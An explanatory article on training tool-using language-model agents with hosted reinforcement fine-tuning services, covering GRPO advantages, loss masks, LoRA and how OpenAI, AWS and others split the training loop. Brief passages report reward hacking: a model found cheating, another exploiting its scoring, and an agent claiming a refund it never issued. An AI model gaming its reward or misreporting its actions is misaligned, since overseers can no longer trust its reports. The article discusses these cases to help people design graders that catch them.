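# Training tool-using agents on hosted reinforcement fine-tuning services

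## What is being trained, and who runs which part?

Reinforcement fine-tuning adapts an existing language model to a task by letting it attempt the task, scoring the attempts, and adjusting the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine how it responds) so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. It can be used to train agents, which are language models that work through a job in several steps, calling software tools such as a database search or a refund function and reading the results. Training takes specialised hardware and a lot of engineering, and a few companies rent out both. The customer supplies the tools, the tasks and a way of scoring, while the service holds the model and updates its weights. OpenAI offered this as Agent RFT, on a fine-tuning platform that it is now winding down. Amazon sells it as multi-turn reinforcement learning in SageMaker, its machine-learning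 platform, and the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sells a lower-level version called Tinker.

### One support ticket, from prompt to reward

The AWS documentation page *Multi-turn reinforcement learning* explains the idea with a customer-service worker who asks questions, looks up an account, tries a fix, and learns at the end whether the customer left satisfied. A model in the worker's place might get a ticket that reads "You charged me twice for order 4417."

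The model being trained, called the policy model, starts from a prompt that contains its instructions, a description of each tool, and the ticket. It writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and after some reasoning it writes a request to look up order 4417. The model cannot run anything itself, so the software around it, called the harness, recognises the request, runs the lookup, and appends the result to the text. The result shows two charges of $60, a minute apart. A turn is one model output plus the response to it. On the next turn, with the order record now in its text, the model requests a refund of $60, which the harness carries out and confirms. The model then writes a reply to the customer without calling another tool, and the attempt ends.

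The environment is everything the agent acts on, including the tools, the order database behind them and the ticket. A grader scores the attempt. The grader may be a second model, but a few lines of code are enough here. They give a reward of 1 if the database shows exactly one refund of $60 against order 4417, and 0 otherwise. A rollout is the complete attempt, from first prompt to reward, and a trajectory is the record of it.

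Research systems follow the same cycle. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained models to answer questions with a search engine. The model writes until it completes a search query. The program then runs the query, inserts the retrieved passages into the text, and lets the model continue. The rollout ends when the model gives a final answer or reaches a fixed limit on actions. If an output contains neither a query nor an answer, the program inserts a line pointing out the mistake and lets the model try again.

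### Why not simply train on good transcripts?

A company with a support desk probably has thousands of old tickets that its staff handled well. Supervised fine-tuning would train the model directly on those transcripts, raising the probability it assigns to each next token. This takes little compute, is stable, and teaches the model the form of its output, such as what a valid tool call looks like.

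Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on reinforcement learning, gives two reasons why imitating transcripts may not be enough. Knowing when to search again depends on the question and on what the last search returned, and no set of examples covers every such situation. A model that imitates perfectly is also only as good as whoever wrote the transcripts. Agents have a further problem, because a model that sends a malformed order number ends up in a situation that competent staff never got into, and the transcripts don't show how to get out of it. When the model acts for itself during training, its errors and recoveries become part of the data.

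*DeepSeekMath* (2024) includes a comparison that nearly isolates this effect. The researchers trained two versions of a 1.3-billion-parameter model on correct answers to mathematics questions. One version used answers generated by the model before training, and the other used answers generated by the current model as training progressed. The two did about equally well early on, when the model still resembled its starting point, but the version trained on fresh answers later did clearly better.

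Training a model on its own attempts works only if some of them succeed. Verma's first run stayed at zero reward for 156 steps because the model could not yet do the task. A later search agent failed every time because it wrote malformed queries, until a short round of supervised training on a few hundred good examples enabled some rollouts to succeed. Even a run that works may improve the model less than its reward curve suggests. *DeepSeekMath* found that reinforcement learning improved the answer a model gave most often, but not the chance that at least one of several answers was right. Verma similarly found that first-attempt accuracy rose by about two points while the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts fell by about three. This evidence comes from fairly small models, but it suggests that a customer should expect a more reliable agent on tickets it can already sometimes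 resolve, and be less confident of improvement on tickets it never resolves.

### From four scores to one update

A reward of 1 means little on its own, since the ticket may have been easy. The training program needs a baseline. An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second network to predict the reward and compares each result with the prediction. *DeepSeekMath* introduced a cheaper method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which runs the same task several times and compares the rollouts with one another. These rollouts form a group. If r_i is the reward of rollout i, its advantage is

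A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation

where both the mean and the deviation are those of the group's rewards.

Suppose the agent attempts the double-charge ticket four times. It refunds the duplicate in the first attempt, refunds both charges in the second, refunds the wrong order in the third, and apologises but does nothing in the fourth. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The successful attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.43 = +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.43 = −0.58. The update makes the tokens in the successful attempt more likely and those in the other three less likely.

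When rewards are only 0 or 1 and a fraction p of the group succeeds, each success has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p). A lone success therefore has an advantage of +3.87 among sixteen rollouts, compared with +1.73 among four. Verma dropped the division by the standard deviation when training the search agent because that step biases updates according to task difficulty. *The Cookbook's RL Abstractions*, a Tinker tutorial from Thinking Machines Lab, also only subtracts the mean, which would give +0.75 for a lone success among four rollouts and −0.25 for each failure.

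If all four rollouts fail, every reward equals the mean of 0, so every advantage is 0. The advantages are also 0 if all four succeed. (The standard deviation is 0 in both cases, so programs need a guard against dividing by it.) The model learns nothing from a group with identical scores. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, a group of size G is unanimous with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. For a ticket the agent resolves one time in twenty, this gives 81% of groups of four and 44% of groups of sixteen. Larger groups help, but *RePO* (2025) lists the need for many fresh attempts per task as one of GRPO's main drawbacks. Unanimous groups also make it hard to judge whether a run is working. Verma nearly stopped a healthy run on a 32-billion-parameter model because 70% of its steps showed zero reward, although the model was learning from the rest.

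PPO sometimes works better than GRPO. Jin and colleagues compared the two on four models. GRPO did slightly better on three, but on the fourth, a 7-billion-parameter base model, PPO had an average accuracy of 0.431, compared with 0.350 for GRPO. GRPO also learned faster at first but tended to collapse in long runs.

Standard GRPO gives every token the model wrote in a rollout the same advantage, and *FIPO* (2026) objects that this ignores what each token contributed. In the rollout that refunded both charges, the first step was a good lookup, but its tokens get −0.58 like all the others. Over many groups, the lookup appears in both successes and failures, so its positive and negative advantages partly cancel, while the double refund appears only in failures. AWS tells customers that the model learns which earlier decisions mattered. With a single score per rollout, it can learn this only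 through such averaging, and in longer rollouts, more decisions share that score.

The advantage gives a direction and a rough size for the change. For each token the model wrote, the program divides the token's probability under the current weights by the probability recorded when the model wrote it. The update adjusts the weights to increase this ratio multiplied by the advantage. Clipping removes any gain from moving the ratio more than about 20% from 1 in the direction the advantage favours, which limits how far a single batch can move the model. The program then copies the new weights to the separate system that generates text, and the next batch of rollouts begins.

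Rollouts are on-policy data if the current weights produced them and off-policy data if they came from anywhere else, such as an earlier version of the model, a different model or the company's own staff. A rollout's staleness is the number of updates between the weights that produced it and the weights that learn from it. The ratio and the clip are partly meant to handle a little staleness. When rollouts are very stale, the ratios no longer mean what the formula assumes, and Verma warns that the loss (the number that training drives down) won't show the problem.

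### Tokens the model reads but did not write

By the end of the rollout, the text contains the model's reasoning, its two tool calls and its reply, along with the order record and the refund confirmation, which came from the environment. The model has to read the environment's outputs, because without the order record it could not know that there was a duplicate or its amount. But it should not be trained to produce them. If the program applied the advantage of +1.73 to the whole text, it would teach the model to predict the contents of order 4417 as though the model had chosen them.

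The remedy is a loss mask, a list with a 1 for each token the model wrote and a 0 for every other token. The program computes the loss only where the mask is 1. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains a model to query databases, masks tool results, though the model can still see them in later turns. The paper gives two reasons for the mask. Without it, the model would earn credit for memorising database rows, and tokens the model didn't choose would distort the update.

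The mask's effect can be large. Jin and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with and without it, and average accuracy on seven question-answering datasets was 0.431 with the mask and 0.343 without. *Tool-Star* (2025) reports that when the researchers removed the mask while training a 3-billion-parameter model with several tools, the reward fell quickly to −1 and the model continued to exploit the scoring. The paper contrasts this with earlier findings from single-tool training and suggests that feedback from several tools makes training less stable. Both experiments used small models, so the size of the effect may not carry over to larger ones, but the argument for the mask does not depend on scale. Hosted services also have to track which tokens are trainable. AWS's *Training job submission* lists counts of trainable and non-trainable tokens among the figures that SageMaker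 logs at each step.

### Training an add-on instead of the whole model

Updating every weight of a large model for every customer would be expensive. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves each original weight matrix W fixed and trains two much smaller matrices, A and B, whose scaled product is added to W: W′ = W + γBA, where γ is a constant. A and B together are called an adapter, and its rank is the size of the small dimension they share. LoRA suits hosted services because one server can use a single copy of the original model with many customers' adapters. A SageMaker run, for instance, produces an adapter.

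Training only a LoRA adapter seems to sacrifice little performance in reinforcement learning. In Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, adapters matched full fine-tuning on mathematics problems even at rank 1, the smallest possible. The explanation is that one score per rollout carries very little information. Roughly 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each, at one bit per attempt, come to 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for the 8-billion-parameter model in the experiment has 3 million parameters. This is good evidence about single-answer tasks, but the experiments did not test long tool use, and the company sells LoRA training. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), a review, cites a comparable result for PPO with human feedback. However, *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that the two methods leave weight matrices with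 very different structure, so equal test scores do not make the two models interchangeable.

### Who runs which part

The ticket example had five parts: the weights, the harness, the tools, the grader, and the training algorithm that turns trajectories into updates. All three services hold the weights during training, and the customer provides the tools and the grader. The services differ in who runs the harness and who controls the algorithm.

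The service may call the customer's tools, as Agent RFT did. Hang and Zhou (2025) explained on OpenAI's behalf in *Agent Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* that the model called tools at the customer's public web endpoints, and that after each rollout the service called another endpoint for the reward.

The service may instead call the customer's whole agent, as SageMaker does. The agent runs in the customer's software, requests each model output from AWS, and reports the reward at the end. Agent RFT and SageMaker are both managed loops, in which the service runs the training procedure and the customer only adjusts settings.

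The customer can also run the training loop. Tinker provides training primitives, low-level calls that sample from the model, compute gradients (the direction in which each weight should move) and update the weights. The customer's program controls when each call is made and what advantages are used.

| | Service calls the customer's tools (Agent RFT) | Service calls the customer's agent (SageMaker) | Customer runs the loop (Tinker) |
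|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Service | Service | Service |
| Harness | Service | Customer | Customer |
| Tools | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| Grader | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| Training algorithm | Service | Service | Customer writes the loop; service computes gradients and applies updates |

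## How did OpenAI's Agent RFT let a model call customers' tools during training?

OpenAI built Agent RFT on an earlier service, reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT), which trained a model on single responses and opened to developers in May 2025. The customer supplied a grader and a file of prompts, along with any reference answers the grader needed. For each prompt, the service sampled several responses from o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models, and trained the model on the grader's scores. OpenAI's guide to the service, *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, describes a model that answers questions about a company's security policy, such as whether it has a dedicated security team. The model replies with a verdict (yes, no or needs review) and a short explanation. One grader compares the verdict with the correct one, another model scores the explanation from 0 to 1, and the reward is the average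 of the two.

In this set-up, the model went straight from the prompt to its response. OpenAI let graders read any tool calls in the response, so a customer could have rewarded a well-formed request to look up order 4417. But the service did not run the lookup, so the model got no practice in using the result. Developers noticed this limitation immediately. In *Fine-tuning updates*, a forum thread about the launch, they asked to run graders on their own servers and to train agents over several turns, with a reward for the final outcome.

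OpenAI announced two features for a private beta of RFT on GPT-5 in *Introducing AgentKit* on 6 October 2025. The model could now call the customer's tools during a rollout, and the service could fetch the reward from the customer's own server at the end.

Hang and Zhou said these additions marked the first time OpenAI had let its models "interact with the outside world" during training. They presumably meant that the tools ran on other companies' servers, where OpenAI did not control what they returned. Training with tools was not new in itself, since Zi and Hang mentioned in *Fine Tuning the Enterprise*, a talk from December 2025, that OpenAI trains its models in-house on the shell commands of its coding agent, Codex, and the search tools of its research agent, Deep Research. They added that a customer whose tools closely resembled OpenAI's own would get a capable agent without further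 training. Agent RFT was for companies with less familiar tools, which a model without this training might call too often or with the wrong inputs.

### One rollout, two companies

Microsoft, which also sells access to OpenAI's models, ran its own private preview of the same two features on o4-mini and GPT-5. Microsoft's *Agentic Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes the messages in more detail than OpenAI's engineers did in their talks. The numerical limits in Microsoft's preview may have differed from OpenAI's, but the sequence of calls appears to be the same.

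To start a job, the customer chose a base model, uploaded training and validation tasks, and listed the tools, each with a name, a web address and any access key it required. The customer also gave the grader's address. A rollout of the double-charge ticket would then have gone as follows.

1. The service starts the rollout and assigns it a unique identifier, say trace_7f3.
2. The model reasons for a while and writes a request to look up order 4417. The service sends the request to the customer's lookup address, with the identifier attached.
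3. The customer's server runs the lookup and returns the two charges of $60. The service adds them to the model's text, and the model continues.
4. The model requests a refund of $60. The service sends this to the refund address with the same identifier, and the customer's server records the refund under trace_7f3.
5. The model writes its reply without requesting another tool, which ends the rollout.
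6. The service sends the grader the reply, the original task and the identifier. The grader checks what happened under trace_7f3 and returns a single number.

The customer's server needs the identifier because the service attempts the same ticket several times, possibly at once. If all the attempts shared one order database, the first refund would change the data for the others, and in a later attempt the model might correctly conclude that there was nothing left to refund. With the identifier, the server can give each attempt its own copy of the order. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, gave each attempt a separate virtual machine.

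Grading depends on the identifier too. An agent can write "I've refunded your $60" without issuing the refund, and a grader given only the final reply would reward it either way. A grader that can look up trace_7f3 can check whether the agent issued the refund. It can also count the tool calls or reward the use of one tool over another.

Customers could host the grader themselves or use one of the alternatives Zi and Hang listed: a string comparison, a Python script, a judge model, or a weighted sum of several graders. Zi and Hang recommended that customers host the grader when the scoring needed sensitive data, specialised tools or a complex environment.

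Customers hosted the tools, and because the model could call several at once, Microsoft told customers to make sure that simultaneous calls did not interfere with one another. If a tool rejected a request as invalid (an HTTP status code in the 400s), Microsoft's service showed the error to the model so that it could correct itself. If the tool failed (a code in the 500s), the service retried the call up to three times and discarded the rollout if it still failed.

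This division seems sensible, since a model should learn from its own mistakes and should not lose reward because a server crashed. But it relies on the customer's tools reporting errors accurately. If a malformed order number crashes the lookup tool, the service discards the rollouts in which the model made that mistake, so the model never learns to avoid it. Retries are also risky, because a refund tool that issues a refund but fails to confirm it could pay out twice unless it recognises the repeated request.

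Most companies would not want a model in training to issue real refunds. When an audience member asked about unsafe or unavailable tools, Hang said that customers had built mock versions. He thought these worked well for teaching a model to send valid inputs, but much less well for teaching it to reason about results, because a mock search tool, for instance, has to return what the real knowledge base would have returned.

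### Penalising the eleventh tool call

An agent that keeps searching is slow and expensive, so Agent RFT let customers set a limit on tool calls. The service cut off and penalized any rollout that exceeded it. Hang and Zhou showed three example rollouts with a limit of ten calls. Two reached an eleventh call and got a reward of −1, while the third gave a final answer within the limit and got 0.7.

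OpenAI's engineers did not name the algorithm that turned these rewards into updates, but the GRPO formula illustrates the effect. The three rewards have a mean of −0.43 and a standard deviation of 0.80, so the finished rollout would get an advantage of +1.41 and the other two −0.71 each. An update with these advantages would discourage the repeated searches that took those two over the limit.

The penalty alone does not distinguish between three calls and nine, since either would earn 0.7. It can still push the average well below ten, because the number of calls varies between attempts and an agent that averages nine will exceed ten much more often than one that averages four. To reward every avoided call, a customer could have the grader count the calls recorded under the rollout's identifier and subtract a little from the score for each.

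A call budget can also lead to bad habits. Suppose a wrong answer scores 0 and exceeding a ten-call budget scores −1. An agent that has used its ten calls and is still unsure then does better by guessing than by checking one more document. Tasks that need eleven calls become impossible. A customer would be wise to check how many calls successful rollouts take before choosing a limit.

Hang and Zhou said that models learned to stay within the budget while performing as well as before or better. Zi and Hang showed one such run on FinQA, a set of questions that require calculations from financial reports. The original benchmark supplies the relevant report with each question. OpenAI's engineers made the task harder by having the model find the report among about 2,800 documents, using at most ten tool calls. The model had three tools, which searched the documents, listed files and opened a file.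 A judge model graded the numerical answers because an exact comparison would have failed correct answers that used different units or formatting. Over about 50 training steps, the model's reward rose while it used fewer tool calls and reasoning tokens.

That result fits the claim, but Zi and Hang did not compare it with a run that had no limit, so some of the saving may have come from the model learning where to look. Their customers' results, such as the disappearance of the longest runs at the code-review company Qodo, do not show whether the limit was the cause either.

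### When OpenAI advised using it

Hang and Zhou told customers to try everything else first and use training only for the problems that remained. They advised collecting training and test tasks that closely match real traffic, measuring how well the untrained model does on them, and then improving the prompt and the task. Improving the task could mean simplifying the job, adding or removing tools, or making the tools return more useful results. If an agent refunds both charges because the refund tool's description is ambiguous, rewriting the description takes a few minutes. InfoQ's *OpenAI at QCon AI NYC* reports Hang's view that such fixes often help a lot but can stop helping on tasks that need consistent reasoning across many tool calls.

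The task also needs a clear definition of success. In its guide to the earlier service, OpenAI suggested testing this by having several experts do the task independently, with only the instructions and information that the model gets. If they don't reach the same answers, the task is probably too ambiguous to train on.

A model may be unable to learn even a clear task. Hang and Zhou said that a task looks learnable when more samples turn up better solutions. To check this, the customer runs the untrained model on the task many times and sees whether some attempts score higher than others and whether the best score keeps rising with more attempts. If the agent resolves a ticket one time in twenty, the chance of at least one success rises from 5% with one attempt to 19% with four and 56% with sixteen. If the agent can never resolve the ticket, the chance stays at zero and every group of rollouts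 has identical scores. OpenAI also warned customers of the earlier service that RFT could not improve a model with a 0% success rate.

The sign can mislead when a task is easy to guess. On a yes-or-no question, a model that guesses at random has a 94% chance of being right at least once in four attempts. Training would then reward whatever reasoning came before the lucky answer. OpenAI therefore advised customers to replace multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones. The refund ticket is harder to pass by luck, since the agent has to get both the order and the amount right.

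OpenAI recommended starting Agent RFT with several dozen to a few hundred examples. Hang and Zhou said that some customers had succeeded with about ten, though they did not say on which tasks or how large the gains were.

### What the customer could not see or change

Customers used the trained model through the same interface as any other OpenAI model. They did not receive its weights, so they could not run it elsewhere or continue its training with another company.

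Customers had little control over the algorithm. OpenAI's guide to the earlier service specifies only that it applied policy-gradient updates, a broad family that includes PPO and GRPO. OpenAI's *Create fine-tuning job*, the public reference for starting a job, lists a grader and hyperparameters (training settings) as inputs to the reinforcement method. The settings listed in OpenAI's *Fine Tuning* include the number of passes through the data, the reasoning effort and a multiplier for the learning rate, which scales the size of each update. Customers could therefore make the updates smaller if a run became unstable, but they could not have used these settings to remove the division by the standard deviation from the advantage, as Verma did.

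The public reference has no field for tools and no option for a hosted grader. Agent RFT customers had to get access through an OpenAI account director, and probably received the extra settings privately. Microsoft's sample jobs, which give some idea of these settings, add the list of tools and a limit of 10 steps per rollout to a short list of hyperparameters.

Customers could see more of the training process than they could change. OpenAI's dashboards plotted the reward on training and validation tasks, the number of reasoning tokens, and the calls to each tool. Microsoft's version also reported how long the tools took and how often they failed. Since every tool call and final answer passed through the customer's servers, the customer could record and read them. Mako, a company that trained GPT-5 to write code for GPUs, read early rollouts and discovered that the model was cheating.

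### The closure

On 7 May 2026, OpenAI told developers that it was closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform in stages. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists the schedule and the retirement dates of the models customers had trained with reinforcement learning.

| Date | What OpenAI scheduled |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organisations that have never fine-tuned a model can no longer start jobs |
| 2 July 2026 | Organisations that have not used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days can no longer start jobs |
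| 23 October 2026 | o4-mini shuts down, including fine-tuned versions |
| 11 December 2026 | GPT-5 (the original version of August 2025) shuts down |
| 6 January 2027 | Remaining customers can no longer start jobs |

Existing fine-tuned models continue to work until OpenAI retires their base model. Self-serve reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT) probably ended before the official date. OpenAI's guide lists o4-mini as the only model available for RFT, so customers would have had no model left to train after 23 October. OpenAI had announced o4-mini's retirement in April, two weeks before the closure, and a developer in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* called it the first sign that fine-tuning was doomed.

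It is less clear whether Agent RFT also closed. OpenAI's notice covers the self-serve platform and does not mention Agent RFT, which customers could not sign up for on their own. OpenAI does not appear to have said publicly what happened to it. A private arrangement could in principle have outlasted the platform, but the models trained under it have the same retirement dates. An agent built on the original GPT-5 should stop working on 11 December 2026, unless its owner is one of the customers who get dedicated capacity from OpenAI after a shutdown.

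In December 2025, someone asked Hang what happens to a fine-tuned model once a better base model comes out. He said the customer's tools and grader stay the same, so the customer picks the new model from a menu and runs the training again. Five months later, OpenAI began to withdraw that option from self-serve customers. These customers still own their tools, tasks and grader, but they now need another service to use them.

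Microsoft may be one. Microsoft (2026) moved GPT-5 RFT out of preview on 30 May, three weeks after OpenAI's notice, and made it available to approved customers with a service guarantee. However, the announcement does not mention tool calling, and the service also depends on how long Microsoft keeps offering GPT-5.

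## How can a service train an agent that runs in the customer's own software?

Agent RFT customers supplied the tools, but OpenAI's harness ran the rollout. A company's finished support agent may summarise a long ticket before continuing, or pass refunds to a second agent with its own instructions, and a model trained in OpenAI's harness would get no practice at either. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, launched SageMaker's multi-turn RL on 3 June 2026. It leaves the whole agent in the customer's software and supplies only the model. According to AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI launches multi-turn reinforcement learning for AI agent model customization* (2026), the service runs the training loop on AWS's machines and charges by the token, so the customer rents no hardware for training.

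### The double-charge ticket on SageMaker

SageMaker sends the customer's agent one request per rollout, rather than one for every tool call as Agent RFT did. For the rest of the rollout, the agent calls the service through an OpenAI-compatible endpoint, a web address that accepts messages in the format of OpenAI's interface. Most agent software can already use that format, so connecting an agent to the policy model mostly requires changing an address.

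AWS's *Preparing your agent* describes the calls between SageMaker and the agent. To start a rollout of the double-charge ticket, SageMaker sends the agent the ticket's text, identifiers for the training job and the rollout, and sampling settings such as the temperature, which controls how varied the model's outputs are. The agent builds its prompt as usual and calls Sample, which returns one output from the policy model. The first output is a request to look up order 4417. The agent runs the lookup on its own systems, adds the two charges to the conversation and calls Sample again. The second output is the refund request, and the third is the reply to the customer. The agent then calls CompleteRollout to mark the rollout as finished and UpdateReward to report the score.

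AWS never contacts the order database and receives the two charges only as text in the next prompt. Because many rollouts run at once, every Sample call carries both identifiers in its headers (labels attached to a web request). The service uses these identifiers to match each output to the right rollout and reward.

In pseudocode, a support agent adapted for training looks like this:

```
@sagemaker_handler                                # new: reports the result to AWS
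function resolve_ticket(request):
    orders = fresh_copy(test_orders)              # new: private data for this rollout
    model  = connect(address = request.endpoint,  # changed: was the production model
                     headers = request.ids,       # new: job and rollout identifiers
                     settings = request.sampling) # changed: was fixed in the agent
    run_agent(model, request.prompt,
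              tools = [look_up(orders), refund(orders)])
    return reward(orders)                         # new: 1 if exactly one $60 refund
```

The function `run_agent`, which contains the agent's instructions, its tool-calling loop and any summarising, is unchanged. The first line is a decorator from AWS's Python library that wraps the function. According to the library's reference, *sagemaker.train.rft*, the decorator makes the two closing calls when the function returns a reward and reports a failure if the function crashes.

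AWS recommends a sampling temperature of 1 for training and 0 for evaluation. Many production agents use a temperature near 0 to keep their behaviour consistent, but in training that would make the rollouts in a group too similar to compare usefully.

On SageMaker, the customer's own code determines which errors reach the model, whereas Microsoft's preview sorted tool failures by status code. The agent should return an error such as a malformed order number to the model as text. If the error crashes the agent instead, the rollout fails, and by default the service retries it up to three times.

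### Two ways to reach the agent

If the customer hosts the agent on Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's hosting service for agents, SageMaker calls it directly. An agent that runs anywhere else needs a forwarder, a short program that runs on demand in AWS Lambda and passes each rollout request to the agent. Unlike the tools in Agent RFT, a SageMaker agent doesn't need a public web address, because the forwarder can put requests in a queue for the agent to collect. The agent does need to be able to make outgoing calls to AWS.

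In AWS's example code for this route, the forwarder waits 120 seconds for the agent to respond, but the agent responds only after it has finished the whole rollout. A customer who copied both would probably get errors on any rollout longer than two minutes, although the service allows ten minutes by default. The agent should instead acknowledge the request immediately and run the rollout in the background.

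### What the customer can set

AWS's *Hyperparameters reference* lists every setting of the managed loop. The main ones are these:

| Setting | Default | Choices |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | PPO | PPO, CISPO, importance sampling |
| Advantage method | GRPO | Nine methods, including RLOO and a per-turn version of GRPO |
| Tasks per step | 128 | 32, 64 or 128 |
| Rollouts per task | 8 | 2 to 32 |
| Training steps | 50 | 1 to 1,000 |
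| LoRA rank | 32 | 16 to 64 |
| Learning rate | 0.00004 | Up to 0.01 |

The three losses differ in whether and how they clip the ratio between a token's current and recorded probabilities. Importance sampling does not clip it, and PPO clips it at 0.8 and 1.2 by default. CISPO caps the ratio only from above, at a recommended value of 6, and lets the probability of bad actions fall freely. AWS warns that CISPO runs tend to collapse between steps 40 and 80, so a 50-step trial could end before the problem appears. AWS suggests importance sampling to newcomers but calls PPO the safe baseline for any first run, which is not quite consistent.

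Customers can choose the advantage method, which Agent RFT's public settings did not allow. Standard RLOO compares each rollout's reward with the average reward of the others in its group. It does not divide by the standard deviation, which is the step that Verma removed. For the four ticket attempts with rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the success gets an advantage of +1 and each failure gets −0.33, compared with +1.73 and −0.58 under GRPO.

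Per-turn rewards address the complaint that GRPO treats every token in a rollout alike. The agent can send UpdateReward a list of scores instead of a single number. In the attempt that refunded both charges, the grader could give the lookup a 1 and the double refund a 0, so the lookup would no longer be penalized for the later mistake. This works only if the customer can tell which turns were good. AWS names the per-turn method but doesn't give its formula, so it is unclear how the method compares rollouts with different numbers of turns.

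The default settings require a lot of data. Each step runs 128 tasks eight times, producing 1,024 rollouts, so 50 steps produce 51,200. By default the service goes through the data once, so a 50-step run would need 6,400 different tickets. A company with 300 could reduce the batch to 32 tickets and go through the data six times, for about 56 steps, but AWS cautions that repeated passes may fit the model too closely to a narrow set of prompts.

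When rewards are all-or-nothing and every rollout in most groups gets the same reward, AWS advises keeping groups moderate in size and using more tasks or steps. With the same number of rollouts, smaller groups can produce more groups that contain both successes and failures. If the agent resolves a typical ticket one time in twenty, splitting the 1,024 rollouts into 128 groups of eight will produce about 43 such groups, while splitting them into 32 groups of 32 will produce only about 26.

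The "full algorithmic control" promised in AWS's *Best practices for multi-turn reinforcement learning in Amazon SageMaker AI* covers the reward and the agent's own loop. Customers can also limit how stale a rollout may be, but they cannot write their own loss or advantage formula, train weights outside the adapter, or change the order of sampling and updating. To write the training loop themselves, they need a lower-level service such as Tinker or SageMaker's separate training sessions.

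### What the customer gets back

SageMaker trains four models, and the base model determines what the customer can take away.

| Base model | AWS regions | Result of training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B (OpenAI) | Virginia, Oregon | LoRA weights |
| Gemma 4 31B (Google) | Oregon | LoRA weights |
| Qwen 3.6 27B (Alibaba) | Oregon | LoRA weights |
| Nova Lite 2.0 (Amazon) | Virginia, Oregon | Model in restricted storage |

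For the three models with public weights, AWS delivers the adapter in the format of Hugging Face, the main public library for such models. Anyone with the adapter and the same base model can run the result, so a customer could keep using the agent even if the training service shut down. OpenAI's customers did not have this option. Nova's weights are not public, and AWS keeps trained Nova models in storage that customers cannot open, but customers can still use them through Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for running models.

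SageMaker saves a checkpoint at every step, and an interrupted job can continue from the last one with the same data and settings. To change the reward or the tickets, the customer starts a new job from the trained adapter. A customer can therefore train on easy tickets before hard ones by running several jobs in sequence. Each new job keeps only the adapter and resets the step count and the optimizer's running averages of past gradients.

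### Agents exchange text, but training needs tokens

When the agent calls Sample, it sends and receives text, but the policy model reads and writes tokens. The update needs the exact tokens the model sampled and the probability of each. Converting tokens to text loses information, because different token sequences can spell the same text.

*Agent Lightning v1.0* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that generates "having" as the two tokens "h" and "aving". The agent stores the word as text and includes it in the next prompt, where the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) divides it into "hav" and "ing". The word is the same, but if the trainer used the second pair, it would compute probabilities for tokens that the model never chose.

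The text itself can also change before it reaches the trainer. Software between the model and the agent usually converts a tool call into a structured object and later back into text, perhaps with different spacing. vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift* warns that this software may also repair invalid tool calls. If the model leaves a bracket out of a refund request and the software restores it, a trainer that uses the repaired text has no record of the mistake. The template that formats a conversation can also change the text. He et al. found that the template for Qwen models can remove a marker that opened the model's earlier reasoning.

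Part of the remedy is to record tokens where the model produces them. vLLM, widely used open-source software for running language models, can now return the token IDs of each prompt and output alongside the text. SageMaker runs the policy model itself, so it can keep this record without involving the agent. AWS says SageMaker's traces include token-level data for every turn.

### Rebuilding a rollout from its model calls

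Once the service has an accurate record of each call, it still has to assemble the calls into training data. He et al. describe this step in much more detail than AWS does. Agent Lightning, Microsoft's software for customers who run their own training, connects to agents in much the same way as SageMaker. The agent sends its model calls to a gateway whose address contains the rollout's identifier. The gateway passes each call to the policy model and records the prompt tokens, the output tokens and their probabilities. When the rollout ends, the trainer collects these records and the reward.

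The record for the ticket has three calls. The simplest approach is to train on each call separately, with the prompt masked so that only the output counts. This is accurate but wasteful, since each prompt repeats the conversation so far. Suppose the first prompt has 1,000 tokens, each output 200 and each tool result 300. The three calls contain 5,100 tokens, while the complete conversation has 2,200. With twenty calls, the calls contain 119,000 tokens and the conversation 10,700.

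Merging the calls removes the repetition, but it is safe only if each prompt begins with exactly the tokens of the previous prompt and output. This condition fails when "having" comes back as different tokens. AReaL and verl Uni-Agent, two other training frameworks, handle this by putting the original tokens back into the later prompt. He et al. object that the model wrote its next output after reading "hav" and "ing", so the trainer would evaluate that output under a prompt the model never received. The objection is sound in principle, but they do not measure how much harm the substitution does.

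Agent Lightning merges two calls only when the tokens match exactly and otherwise starts a new training sample, so a mismatch adds some computation but does not distort the data. Another method stores the calls as a tree, with each shared beginning stored once. This avoids both the extra computation and the distortion but requires substantial changes to the training software.

If a network connection drops and the agent repeats its request, the record contains two outputs for the same prompt, but the agent acted on only one. Agent Lightning keeps only the most recent output. This rule would also discard data from an agent that deliberately sends the same prompt several times and takes a vote among the outputs.

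### When one rollout becomes several samples

Calls can also fail to merge for reasons other than mismatched tokens. If the agent replaces a long conversation with a summary, the next prompt no longer begins with the previous one. If it hands the refund to a second agent, that agent's conversation starts from its own instructions. When He and colleagues trained a coding agent, only 36% of rollouts became a single training sample, and the average rollout became 2.4 samples.

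Splitting rollouts into samples can distort the advantage. If the successful rollout in the four ticket attempts splits into three samples and the failures stay whole, a trainer that calculates the advantage over samples gets rewards of 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean rises from 0.25 to 0.5, the advantage of the success falls from +1.73 to +1, and that of each failure goes from −0.58 to −1. The update now punishes the failures more heavily, although the agent's behavior hasn't changed. He and colleagues report that AReaL and slime, another framework, calculate advantages over samples, while verl Uni-Agent and Nvidia's Polar use whole rollouts, as Agent Lightning does.

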